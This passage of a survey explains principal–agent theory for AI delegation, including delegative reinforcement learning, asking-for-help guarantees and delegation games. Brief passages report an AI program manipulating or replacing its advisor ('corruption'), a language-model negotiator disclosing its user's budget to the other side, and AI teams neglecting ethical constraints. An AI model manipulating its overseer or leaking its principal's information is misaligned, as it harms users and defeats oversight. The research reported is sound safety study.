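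Korinek and Balwit see less of a divide between paying an agent and shaping its goals. They argue that principals use incentives when they can't change what an agent wants, and that people also instil goals in one another, as parents and military leaders do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest arises whenever a program's reward differs from what its designer values, even if nobody gave the program any self-interest. On either view, contract theory can help a designer choose rewards in training, whether or not the finished system cares about being paid.

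Kolt's other objection is that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation, and payment does little to fix that. If hard work raised the friend's chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.65, the stallholder would have to offer a bonus of 13.3. She would keep 4.3, less than half of what she gets by paying him nothing.

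## Learning systems that hand risky choices to an advisor

An agent that lacks competence can sometimes learn by trial and error, but this is dangerous when a single wrong choice does permanent damage. One remedy is to let a learning program hand individual choices to an advisor, usually a person who knows the task. This reverses the earlier roles, because the program delegates and the person decides.

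### One fatal order

Suppose the stallholder installs a program that orders her stock each morning from supplier A or supplier B. One delivers reliably, which earns her 1 a day. The other is a fraudster who will empty her bank account after a single order, so the stall closes and never earns anything again. The program has no information about which is which.

| | Order from A | Order from B |
|---|---|---|
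| First environment | Earns 1, stall stays open | Earns 0 forever |
| Second environment | Earns 0 forever | Earns 1, stall stays open |

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a pair of mirror-image environments like these to show why no program can learn safely on its own. The closed stall is a trap, a state from which the learner can never make up the lost long-run value.

Kosoy measures a learner by its regret, the gap between its expected payoff and that of the best policy for the environment it is actually in. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ just below 1. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the payoff is

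(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

so earning 1 every day is worth exactly 1. Roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) days matter, which we can call the program's horizon.

If the program orders from A on the first day with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, however long the horizon. If a bad order cost only one day's earnings, the program could try both suppliers and lose just 1 − γ, which is close to zero for a long horizon.

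Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem. Some apply only when there are no traps, and others only when the environment resets after each attempt. Still others require the learner only to do well from wherever its past mistakes have left it. A program that had ruined the stall would meet this last standard perfectly, since no order could make any difference. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. This makes them unsuitable for tasks such as controlling a spaceship or performing surgery.

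### Acting only where the advisor might

Kosoy's program has one extra action, which is to delegate. The advisor then chooses, her choice takes effect as if the program had made it, and the program sees both what she did and what happened next. The program starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. It then works as follows:

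1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and finds the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. In each round, it looks up the action that this policy recommends.
3. It checks the action against every hypothesis it still considers possible. If all of them give the advisor some chance of taking that action here, the program takes it. If even one gives her no chance of taking it, the program delegates.
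4. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses in light of the new state and anything the advisor did.
5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If that includes the one it drew, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when no action passes.

The check in step 3 makes sense only if the advisor is reliable. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane for an environment if the advisor meets two conditions in every state. The advisor never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, and so never enters a trap. With probability greater than ε, the advisor also takes an action that is optimal for a learner with a long enough horizon. Every hypothesis must include an ε-sane advisor, so any action the advisor might take is safe.

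In the two-supplier problem, a sane advisor always orders from A in the first environment and always from B in the second. Suppose the program draws the first hypothesis and plans to order from A. Under the second hypothesis, the advisor would never order from A, so the program delegates. She orders from A, which rules out the second hypothesis. The program then orders from A by itself from then on, so it delegates only once and has zero regret.

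The advisor doesn't have to be nearly this good. Suppose there is also a third supplier who is honest but never has any stock, so ordering from him wastes the day but does no other harm. The program has six hypotheses about which supplier is reliable, which is idle and which is the fraudster. Suppose the advisor never uses the fraudster but, out of loyalty, orders from the idle supplier 70% of the time and from the reliable one the other 30%. The program has to delegate until she first uses the reliable supplier, which takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, delegations on average. After that, the program orders from that supplier every day.

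A program that always delegated to this advisor would keep losing 70% of the possible reward forever. A learning program can do much better than its advisor because it observes the rewards itself and needs her only to show which actions are safe.

Dropping improbable hypotheses lets the program take calculated risks. Evidence often makes a hypothesis very unlikely without ruling it out, and a program that guarded against every remaining possibility might never stop delegating. However, there is a small chance that the program drops the true hypothesis.

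### What the guarantee costs

Kosoy proves that the program's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant times the sum of four terms. The terms involve |A|, the number of actions, and t̄, which measures how much harm a recoverable mistake can do.

| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | Dropping the true hypothesis |
| t̄/T | Ending an interval in a worse state than necessary |
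| √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) | Following a plan made for the wrong hypothesis |
| (1 − γ)T ln N (1/ε + \|A\|) / η² | Delegating |

A low threshold η makes the program less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it also keeps false ones in consideration, which causes more delegations. A long interval T reduces the losses from changing plans, but the program then follows a bad plan for longer.

The number of delegations is limited because each one is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty, which starts at an entropy of ln N. The program delegates only when hypotheses it hasn't ruled out disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching her is informative. Kosoy shows that each delegation reduces the entropy, in expectation, by at least an amount proportional to ηε, so the program delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times on average. The factor 1/ε reflects how long the program may wait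 to see her take the best action, as with the loyal advisor above.

If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. For a fixed set of hypotheses, the regret is then of order

(1 − γ)^(1/4),

and the number of delegations is, with high probability, not much more than order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon grows from 10,000 rounds to 100 million, the regret bound falls by a factor of ten and the bound on delegations rises by a factor of ten, so the program delegates in an ever smaller share of rounds.

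The constants can be large. For a guarantee that covers each hypothesis separately, the regret bound also contains the factor

(N⁶ ln N (1/ε + |A|)(t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

With three suppliers, six hypotheses and ε = 0.3, this factor is about 32. Regret can never exceed 1, so even if the remaining constant were 1, the bound would give no information for horizons shorter than about a million days. Yet the program needs only three or four delegations. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that safe learning is possible than as an estimate of how long it takes.

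It also requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and the designer must set η and T in advance for a particular horizon.

The assumption about the advisor rules out even rare fatal mistakes. Suppose that she picks the fraudster by accident once in a thousand orders, and that the program's hypotheses allow for this. Both hypotheses in the two-supplier problem now give her some chance of ordering from either supplier, so every order passes the check. The program therefore never asks her and ruins the stall half the time, although it could learn with near certainty which supplier is reliable by delegating once.

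### When only the advisor sees the reward

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier version of the theory, does allow for occasional fatal mistakes. In it, Kosoy considers a program that doesn't know how its environment works or what counts as a reward. The advisor knows both, and the program has to infer what is valuable from her choices.

This calls for an advisor whose choices are informative about value. Write loss(a) for the long-run value that action a gives up compared with the best action. The advisor's probability of taking it must satisfy

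P(a) ≤ e^(−β·loss(a)) × P(her most likely action),

where β measures how rational she is. Her most likely action must therefore be an optimal one, and the worse an action is, the less likely she is to take it. The loyal advisor, who prefers the idle supplier, fails this condition. A program that could not see the takings would conclude from her orders that the idle supplier was the best.

The program delegates when, according to its current beliefs, every action has an expected loss above 1/(βt^(1/3)), where t is the horizon. If it acts alone in about t rounds, it loses at most about t^(2/3)/β in those rounds. It delegates in about t^(2/3) rounds and loses about 1/β in each, which adds another t^(2/3)/β or so. The total loss shrinks to zero as the horizon grows only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

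A reader of the post objected that such an advisor takes every action with some positive probability, including fatal ones, so the program must sometimes end up in a trap and its regret cannot vanish. Kosoy replied that the probability of entering a trap falls to zero as the horizon grows, because β grows with it. Her example had the same structure as the three suppliers. For a horizon of 1,000 days, t^(2/3) is 100, so β might be 200. Ordering from the fraudster loses nearly all the value, so the advisor is at most e^(−200) times as likely to do that as to order from the reliable supplier. Ordering from the idle supplier loses only one day in a thousand, so the advisor can be up to e^(−0.2), or 0.82, times as likely to do that. The advisor can therefore place 45% of her orders with the idle supplier and still meet the condition.

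The reply is correct about the theorem, but the theorem assumes an advisor who becomes more careful as the stakes rise. An advisor whose rate of fatal slips is fixed would not meet this condition. If she chose the fraudster once in a thousand orders and the program delegated 100 times, the stall would have about a 10% chance of ruin. With a horizon of a million days and 10,000 delegations, ruin would be almost certain. People take more care over choices that could ruin them, but the theorem requires the chance of a fatal slip to fall exponentially.

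Kosoy moved to the direct version later that year, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). Because the program could now see the rewards, she no longer had to assume that the advisor usually chooses well. She conceded that the new assumption was still unrealistic for humans. It requires the advisor to be able to avoid every catastrophe without help, so the theory is unsuitable for modelling an AI system that people build to prevent catastrophes.

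Both posts also address what Kosoy calls corruption, in which a program manipulates its advisor, replaces her or tampers with her communication channel. Her choices would then no longer be a useful guide. The theorems cover this case if the advisor avoids corrupt states while she is still reliable. The 2019 paper omits the topic for lack of space, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work.

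### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of hypotheses works for three suppliers but not for a hospital, where no two patients are exactly alike. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with a measure of how similar two situations are. In each round, the program sees a situation and either acts or asks an advisor, called a mentor in the paper. It never observes rewards, and the advisor's answers are its only feedback.

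The initial objective is survival alone. The payoff in a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T rounds, and regret is the advisor's probability of survival minus the program's. Both this total regret and the share of rounds in which the program asks the advisor should approach zero as T grows. In ordinary learning problems, it is enough for the average regret per round to approach zero, but here a program with a small constant risk in each round is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

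The assumption that replaces the hypotheses is local generalisation. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff from action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the advisor's action there. For some number L and any two situations x and y,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(y))| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

If x and y are close together, doing in x what the advisor would do in y is nearly as safe as doing what she would do in x.

Local generalisation is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a program that asks the advisor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the advisor never does. In their construction, situations are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and learning which one doesn't help with any other section. The wrong action is slightly risky in the middle of a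 section and harmless at its edges, so local generalisation still holds.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the program asks 1,000 times. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the probability of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

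The program can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the advisor's and is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. For instance, a doctor might treat every spot on an X-ray that is above a certain size. Her answer about one spot then shows what she would do about many others. The class needs a finite Littlestone dimension or, if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, a finite VC dimension. Both measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the policies in the class can fit.

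The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict what the advisor would do, and it asks her in randomly chosen rounds to improve the predictions, which limits the number of mistakes. Before following a prediction, it looks for the nearest past situation in which she answered an out-of-the-ordinary question with that same action. If none is close enough, it asks her. This check limits the harm a mistake can do.

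### From survival to reward

A program could survive by doing nothing useful, so the 2024 paper ends with the question of whether a program can also earn high rewards when some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The paper redefines regret as the advisor's expected total reward minus the program's when both start from the same state and each then follows its own sequence of states. A program that falls into a trap therefore adds to its regret in every later round.

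The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. To track the orders of magnitude, we take T = 10,000 rounds and situations that differ in one respect, such as size, and ignore constants and logarithms.

The starting point is a standard method that receives the advisor's answer in every round and makes only a few mistakes in total. In the first reduction, the program asks the advisor in a random tenth of the rounds, 1,000 in all, and learns only from those answers. It may make about ten times as many mistakes, or around 10, because it gets no correction in the other rounds.

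The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar situations, with a maximum distance of 0.01. By local generalisation, each mistake now increases the chance of an irreversible error by at most 0.01 × L, so ten mistakes increase it by at most 0.1 × L. The check requires only about 100 further questions for each action, because about 100 points spaced 0.01 apart cover a line of length 1.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues divide the lost reward into what the program loses by acting differently from the advisor in the states it visits, and what it loses by ending up in worse states than she would. If an error changes the program's path, the program can lose at most the full reward of all T rounds. With T = 10,000 and a total chance of such an error of 0.1 × L, the expected loss is at most about 0.1 × L × 10,000, or 0.1 × L per round. This step requires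 local generalisation to hold for the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

In general, if situations differ in n respects, both the regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again leaving out constants and logarithms. The exponent is always below 1, so the average regret and the share of rounds with a question both go to zero. But with more dimensions, the program needs many more examples before most new situations are close to an old one.

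| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Share of rounds with a question after a million rounds | Rounds until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

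Measuring the distance between situations is a more basic difficulty. Suppose the stallholder's bank will close her account if any order exceeds £1,000. Orders of £999 and £1,001 are almost the same size, but only the second would close her account. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps for spots larger than 3 mm. They reply that a good encoding would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The program does not need to know the encoding, only how far each new situation is from the old ones. But whoever supplies those distances must already know where the dangerous boundaries are, or have a detector that finds them. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.

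### What each theory asks of the advisor

The theories differ most in how good the advisor has to be and whether the program can surpass her.

| | Does the program use rewards? | What the advisor must do | What the program achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse version | No | Choose the best action most often, and make costly errors exponentially rare | Nearly the best possible |
| Direct version | Yes | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take an optimal action | Nearly the best possible |
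| Plaut and colleagues | No | Follow a policy from a known, learnable class, with answers that carry over to similar situations | Nearly as much as the advisor |

Plaut and colleagues don't assume that the advisor is any good, so the value of their guarantee depends on how good she is. If she orders from the fraudster, so will the program. With the loyal advisor, who wastes 70% of her orders, a program that matched her would waste them too, while Kosoy's would soon stop. But an advisor who made rare fatal mistakes would endanger Kosoy's program, whereas a program that only has to match its advisor can tolerate as much risk as she takes. All three conditions concern what the advisor actually does, whereas total trust concerns what a principal expects of an agent.

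In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) also let the program match or exceed its advisor. Their program considers a set of models of the world and chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable one. This pessimism discourages it from exploring, so it defers to the advisor. In the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the advisor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues object that this kind of guarantee compares the two policies from the program's current state, and so overlooks earlier irreversible errors. Cohen and Hutter address those errors with a separate theorem, which shows that if the program is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance.

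None of these programs can compensate for facts that neither the program nor its advisor can know. If an action is fatal in one environment and essential in another, and nothing visible distinguishes the two beforehand, no policy does well in both. Kosoy's inverse version has a weaker guarantee for an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. The program does about as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs, provided that it starts out treating those beliefs as calibrated, meaning that it would adopt them if it learned what they were. So if the stallholder has good reason to think that the fraudster is honest, her program may order from him.

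## Several principals with an agent each

In the models so far, only one party hands over a decision. If the stallholder's rivals also let software run their stalls, her earnings depend both on how well her own program serves her and on how the programs interact. Sourbut and colleagues call this a delegation game. It combines two games with the same actions, one with the agents' payoffs and one with the principals'. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

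### Two cars and two passengers

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a utility of 6 from the autobahn and 2 from the beachfront, but congestion reduces each car's utility by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront. The passengers have different preferences about speed and comfort.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
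|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

A car does better on the autobahn whatever the other car does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes the autobahn, and 6 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both cars therefore take the autobahn and average 3, although they would average 4 if they split up. The passengers average 2.5, half of what they would get if the first car took the beachfront.

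The first passenger would rather be on the beachfront while the other car is on the autobahn, but the first car doesn't go there. Sourbut and colleagues call this a control problem. The cars have also failed to avoid congestion that hurts them both, which is a cooperation problem. Solving only the cooperation problem might not help the passengers much, because the cars' average is the same whichever of them gives way. If the second car takes the beachfront, the passengers average only 3.

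### Four measures

Either problem can come from what the agents want or from how competent they are, so Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each with a best value of 1.

Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten, or adding a constant, doesn't change their preferences, so each utility function first needs a standard scale. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value and divide by a measure of size, m. If û and u are the standardised utilities of the principal and the agent, individual alignment is

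IA = 1 − ½ × size(û − u).

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. For the cars, Sourbut and colleagues take the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs as the central value, and the largest absolute value as the size. In the order of the table, the first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest difference is 4/3, so the first car scores 1/3, while the second scores 5/6. The scores depend on the choice of scale. With the averages and Euclidean distances that they use in their experiments, the cars would score 0.24 and 0.90.

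Collective alignment measures how far the agents agree with one another. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the agents' joint welfare:

CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σmⱼ) × size(μ − uᵢ).

Here μ is the imaginary agent's utility, the average of the agents' standardised utilities weighted by their sizes. For the cars, μ is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. Each car's standardised utility differs from μ by at most 2/3, so the collective alignment is 1/3.

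Conflicting preferences limit what even perfect cooperation can achieve. The cars would average 6 if each got its favourite outcome, but the best available average is 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between two such averages is at most K × Σmᵢ × (1 − CA)/n, where n is the number of agents and K is a constant that depends on how one measures size. K is 1 for the cars, so the bound is 6 × (2/3)/2 = 2, which equals the actual gap.

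Individual capability is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent gets, given what the others do:

IC = (payoff − worst available) / (best available − worst available).

A car that chose the autobahn at random 90% of the time would score 0.9.

Collective capability measures how far the agents can improve on selfish play, whether through communication, commitments or shared norms. Let w\* be the highest average welfare the agents could reach, w₀ the lowest in any Nash equilibrium, and w_ε the lowest in any combination of strategies that fits their individual capabilities. Agents with collective capability CC achieve at least

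w_ε + CC × (w\* − w₀).

If the cars never make individual mistakes, this is 3 + CC. They may end up in the congested equilibrium if CC is 0, and always split up if CC is 1.

### When loyal agents fail their principals

Suppose Tanya and Cinque, the prisoners of the earlier example, each send a lawyer who wants exactly what the client wants and never makes a mistake. The payoffs are now 1 for confessing alone, 0.99 each for joint silence, 0.01 each for joint confession and 0 for staying silent alone. Confessing still gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both lawyers have their clients confess, and each client gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Sourbut and colleagues use a game like this to prove that the principals' loss can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible payoffs, even with perfect individual alignment and capability.

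Principals can do badly even when their interests are nearly identical. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a sum from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower sum, but whoever named less gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, and both do well if both name 100. But each would then gain by naming 99 instead, and the same reasoning applies at every lower sum until both name 2. As the number of possible sums grows, collective alignment approaches 1, and so does the share of the possible payoff that the principals lose. To avoid this loss, the agents need some way to stop undercutting each other.

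Small mistakes by each agent can also add up to a large loss. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C, and each gets 1 if both choose A. Otherwise, an agent gets 0.01 for choosing A, 0.009 for choosing B if the other agent also chose B, and nothing in all other cases. If the other agent chooses B, an agent can get at most 0.01, so choosing B, which gets it 0.009, scores 0.9 for individual capability. If both agents choose B, each gets 0.009 instead of the 1 they would get if both chose A.

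The main theorem combines these sources of loss. The gap between the principals' best possible average welfare and what they actually get is at most

(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R,

where m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's utilities. The first term is the cost of misaligned agents, and the second is the cost of their mistakes and failures to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' welfare into the principals'. It lies between the lowest and highest of the ratios m̂ᵢ/mᵢ.

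The remainder R arises because the agents may weight the principals differently than the principals' own welfare requires. Suppose a ferry has one space left, worth 9 to the first passenger and 3 to the second. Each passenger's car wants its own passenger to have the space, so both cars are perfectly aligned, but the first car values this at 1 and the second at 2. If the cars cooperate to maximise their own total, they give the space to the second passenger, and the passengers average 1.5 instead of 4.5. The result is still Pareto optimal, since giving the space to the first passenger would make the second worse off. Unless the ratios m̂ᵢ/mᵢ are equal, perfect alignment and perfect cooperation guarantee only Pareto optimality. R can be set to zero when the ratios are equal or when the agents fully agree.

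For the two cars on the autobahn, with r = 2/3, the bound on the passengers' loss is 3.67, made up of 2.33 for misalignment, 0.67 for failed cooperation and 0.67 for the remainder. The passengers actually lose 2.5. They would lose only 3.5 in the worst outcome, with both cars on the beachfront, so the bound doesn't exclude any outcome here. The theorem is more useful for showing which failures can hurt the principals than for predicting how much they will lose.

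### Experiments and estimates

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games. In one experiment, they varied one measure at a time and kept the others at 0.9, using 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' average welfare rose as each measure increased. Sourbut and colleagues concluded that alignment mattered more than capability in this experiment because coordinating is easy with so few outcomes. Welfare still rose with each measure in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were lower. Random payoffs are convenient for testing the mathematics, but they may have little in common with the situations in which people would use such agents.

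Calculating the measures exactly requires knowing every payoff, so Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play in 100 random games with between ten and 10,000 outcomes. They found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing the two parties' payoffs in the outcomes that occur, but estimating capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, which competent agents may never show.

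To estimate collective capability, they divide the lowest average welfare the agents get when acting together by the highest. They assume that payoffs are never negative, and even with unlimited data the estimate is only an upper limit on the true value. If the cars had no collective capability, their average welfare might be anywhere from 3 to 4, so the estimate would be 3/4 = 0.75 when the true value was 0. If an observer saw them take the autobahn together every time, the estimate would be 3/3 = 1. Individual capability can be estimated in a similar way, but this requires seeing the agents act alone.

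Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent a known objective. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this for language models that bargain over supply contracts, and compares their play with the theoretical equilibrium. Poor results then reflect the agent's competence, not a difference in values. Principals may not notice differences in competence. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), Anthropic ran pilots in which models traded on behalf of its employees, and the model's quality affected prices without the employees noticing.

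Alignment may also be harder to estimate than in random games, because an agent that serves its user well in private may behave differently when it deals with someone else. In a rental negotiation described in *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints to the other side. Training against adversaries reduced such leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a conflict between loyalty to the principal and helpfulness to the person the agent is talking to, which doesn't arise when the agent talks only to its user.

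### One principal dividing decisions among agents

A principal may have several agents who want different things, and she can influence the result by choosing who decides what. *Delegating Decisions in Strategic Settings* (Kraus and Wooldridge, 2012) models this with Boolean games, in which every decision is a yes or a no. Each agent controls some of the decisions and has a goal, written as a logical formula about all of them. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The principal assigns the decisions and then takes no further part.

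Their example has two decisions and two agents. We can picture the decisions as two walls, each to be painted blue or white, and the agents as two decorators. Max wants the walls to match, and Connie wants them to differ.

| Who decides | Equilibria | At least one blue wall | Two blue walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max decides both | Both blue, or both white | Possible | Possible |
| One wall each | None | No | No |
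| Connie decides both | One blue and one white | Certain | Impossible |

If each controls one wall and random choices are excluded, as they are in this model, there is no equilibrium, because whoever is dissatisfied can always repaint. An owner who wants at least one blue wall should put Connie in charge of both. For an owner who wants two blue walls, the only option is to put Max in charge of both, but this doesn't guarantee the result because two white walls would suit him equally well. Kraus and Wooldridge call it weak delegation if the principal's goal holds in at least one equilibrium, and strong delegation if an equilibrium exists and the goal holds in all of them.

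In a longer paper with the same title, Dunne, Harrenstein and colleagues (2020) describe a prime minister who must fill the ministries of finance, energy and trade from three candidates: an environmentalist, a libertarian and a populist. She wants a set of policies that at least two of them support. With the environmentalist at energy, the libertarian at finance and the populist at trade, there is no equilibrium, because some minister always wants to change course. If the environmentalist and the populist swap posts, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which taxes stay low and the country phases out coal. Both the environmentalist and the libertarian support these policies.

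Finding a good assignment is hard in general. Three agents and twenty decisions allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, assignments. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here, even checking a proposed assignment and outcome requires a search, to confirm that no agent could do better by changing some combination of its decisions. Weak delegation is therefore complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP, meaning it is among the hardest problems at that level. It is no harder than determining whether a game whose decisions are already assigned has any equilibrium. Strong delegation is complete for the next level, Σ₃ᵖ, because the principal must also rule out every bad equilibrium. These results concern the worst case, so small or simply structured problems may still be easy.

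Agents might also trade responsibilities among themselves afterwards. Dunne and colleagues prove that there is always an assignment under which no group of agents can all gain by trading. But there may be no assignment that also prevents trades in which some members of a group gain and the others are no worse off. Finding a stable assignment that achieves the principal's goal is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

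If the principal can't choose who controls what, she can pay the agents instead. In *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023), the principal observes only some of the decisions and rewards agents based on what she observes. Her contract must lead the agents to achieve her goal and let her verify that they have.

### Sharing agents and using teams

In practice, principals and agents are often not matched one to one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent usually answers to its developer, the organisation that deploys it, an operator and a user, whose interests may conflict. The agent's alignment with "its principal" is then undefined until somebody decides whose interests come first.

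Principals with a shared agent may pay him together or compete for him. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports Karavaev's condition for paying together. Some action must bring each principal at least as much income as the profit she could make by hiring the agent alone, and the total profit from that action must be at least the sum of those separate profits. Suppose two stallholders could each make a profit of 2 by hiring a helper alone. If a joint job costs the helper 4 and brings each stallholder 5, the total profit is 6, which exceeds their combined separate profits of 4, so they share the cost. If the job brought each stallholder only 3, the total profit would be 2, and one stallholder would outbid the other and pay the helper more than his costs.

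Sharing can also make hidden effort easier to detect. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026) proves that enough identical principals who pool their observations can get almost all the value the agent creates. At the fair, hard work raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. If a hundred stalls depended on the same helper's effort, about 90 would succeed when he worked hard and about 50 when he didn't. The owners could agree to pay him only if at least 70 succeeded, and they would need to offer barely more than enough to compensate him for his effort. They gain nothing by cooperating if each pays him a fixed share of her own earnings.

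A single principal may instead use a team of agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in business consulting and software development. The teams met business goals better but followed their ethical specifications less well. Agents working on narrow parts of a task overlooked constraints on the whole, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones. This resembles the lawyers' failure, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems, because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes, no such study establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

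A principal can benefit from using several agents if they don't have to divide the task. In *ALIGN* (2026), each agent submits one answer and the principal chooses among them. Under the paper's assumptions, she can do at least as well as with one agent, even if the total number of draft answers is the same. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) comes closer to a general theory by modelling several principals, each with a team of agents who have private information. Each principal sets the rules that turn her team's reports into decisions. This model relaxes both the one-to-one pairing and the assumption that principals take no actions.

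### Overriding the agent and comparing payoffs

Full delegation matters in the example of the two cars because if the first passenger could take the wheel, he would turn off onto the beachfront and raise his payoff from 2 to 4. The second passenger's payoff would rise from 3 to 6, and the control and cooperation problems would both disappear. A right to override won't always help, though. For example, Tanya and Cinque would overrule any lawyer who tried to keep them both silent.

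The theorem also needs a common scale for the principals' payoffs. The ferry space should go to the first passenger only if his payoff of 9 and the second passenger's payoff of 3 are on the same scale. Sourbut and colleagues reply that one can describe cooperation in terms of Pareto improvements, which don't require comparing payoffs between people. But both ways of allocating the ferry space are Pareto optimal, so the Pareto criterion doesn't determine who should get it. Nash's bargaining rule selects an outcome without comparing people's units, but it requires a disagreement point, which a delegation game doesn't specify.

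Finally, the model takes each principal's agent as given. A principal who can choose her agent may pick one for its effect on her rivals, even if its preferences differ from her own.

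## Using a delegate as a commitment in bargaining and competition

The stallholder lost money when a commission made her friend order too many umbrellas. If she had a competitor, she might pay him to order too many, because rivals respond to whoever will make the decision. Economists call this strategic delegation. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that being unable to control one's own resources can be an advantage in bargaining. In his 1960 book, he added that a rational player may have good reason to choose irrational agents.

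### A manager who sells too much

Suppose the stallholder and one rival are the only umbrella sellers in town, and each has a manager who decides how many boxes to bring to market. If the managers bring q₁ and q₂ boxes, each box sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂. We ignore costs. Neither manager sees the other's choice before making his own, an arrangement economists call Cournot competition.

A manager who maximises profit brings (12 − q)/2 boxes when the other brings q. Both managers are playing a best response when each brings 4. The price is then 4 and each owner earns 16.

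Now suppose the stallholder commits her manager to bringing 6 boxes, and the rival's manager knows it. His best response is 3 boxes, so the price is 3, the stallholder earns 18 and her rival earns 9. If her manager cared only about her profit, he would want to bring 4.5 boxes against the rival's 3. The rival's manager would expect this and bring more than 3. The stallholder gains because her manager is committed to an action that will not be in her interest when he takes it.

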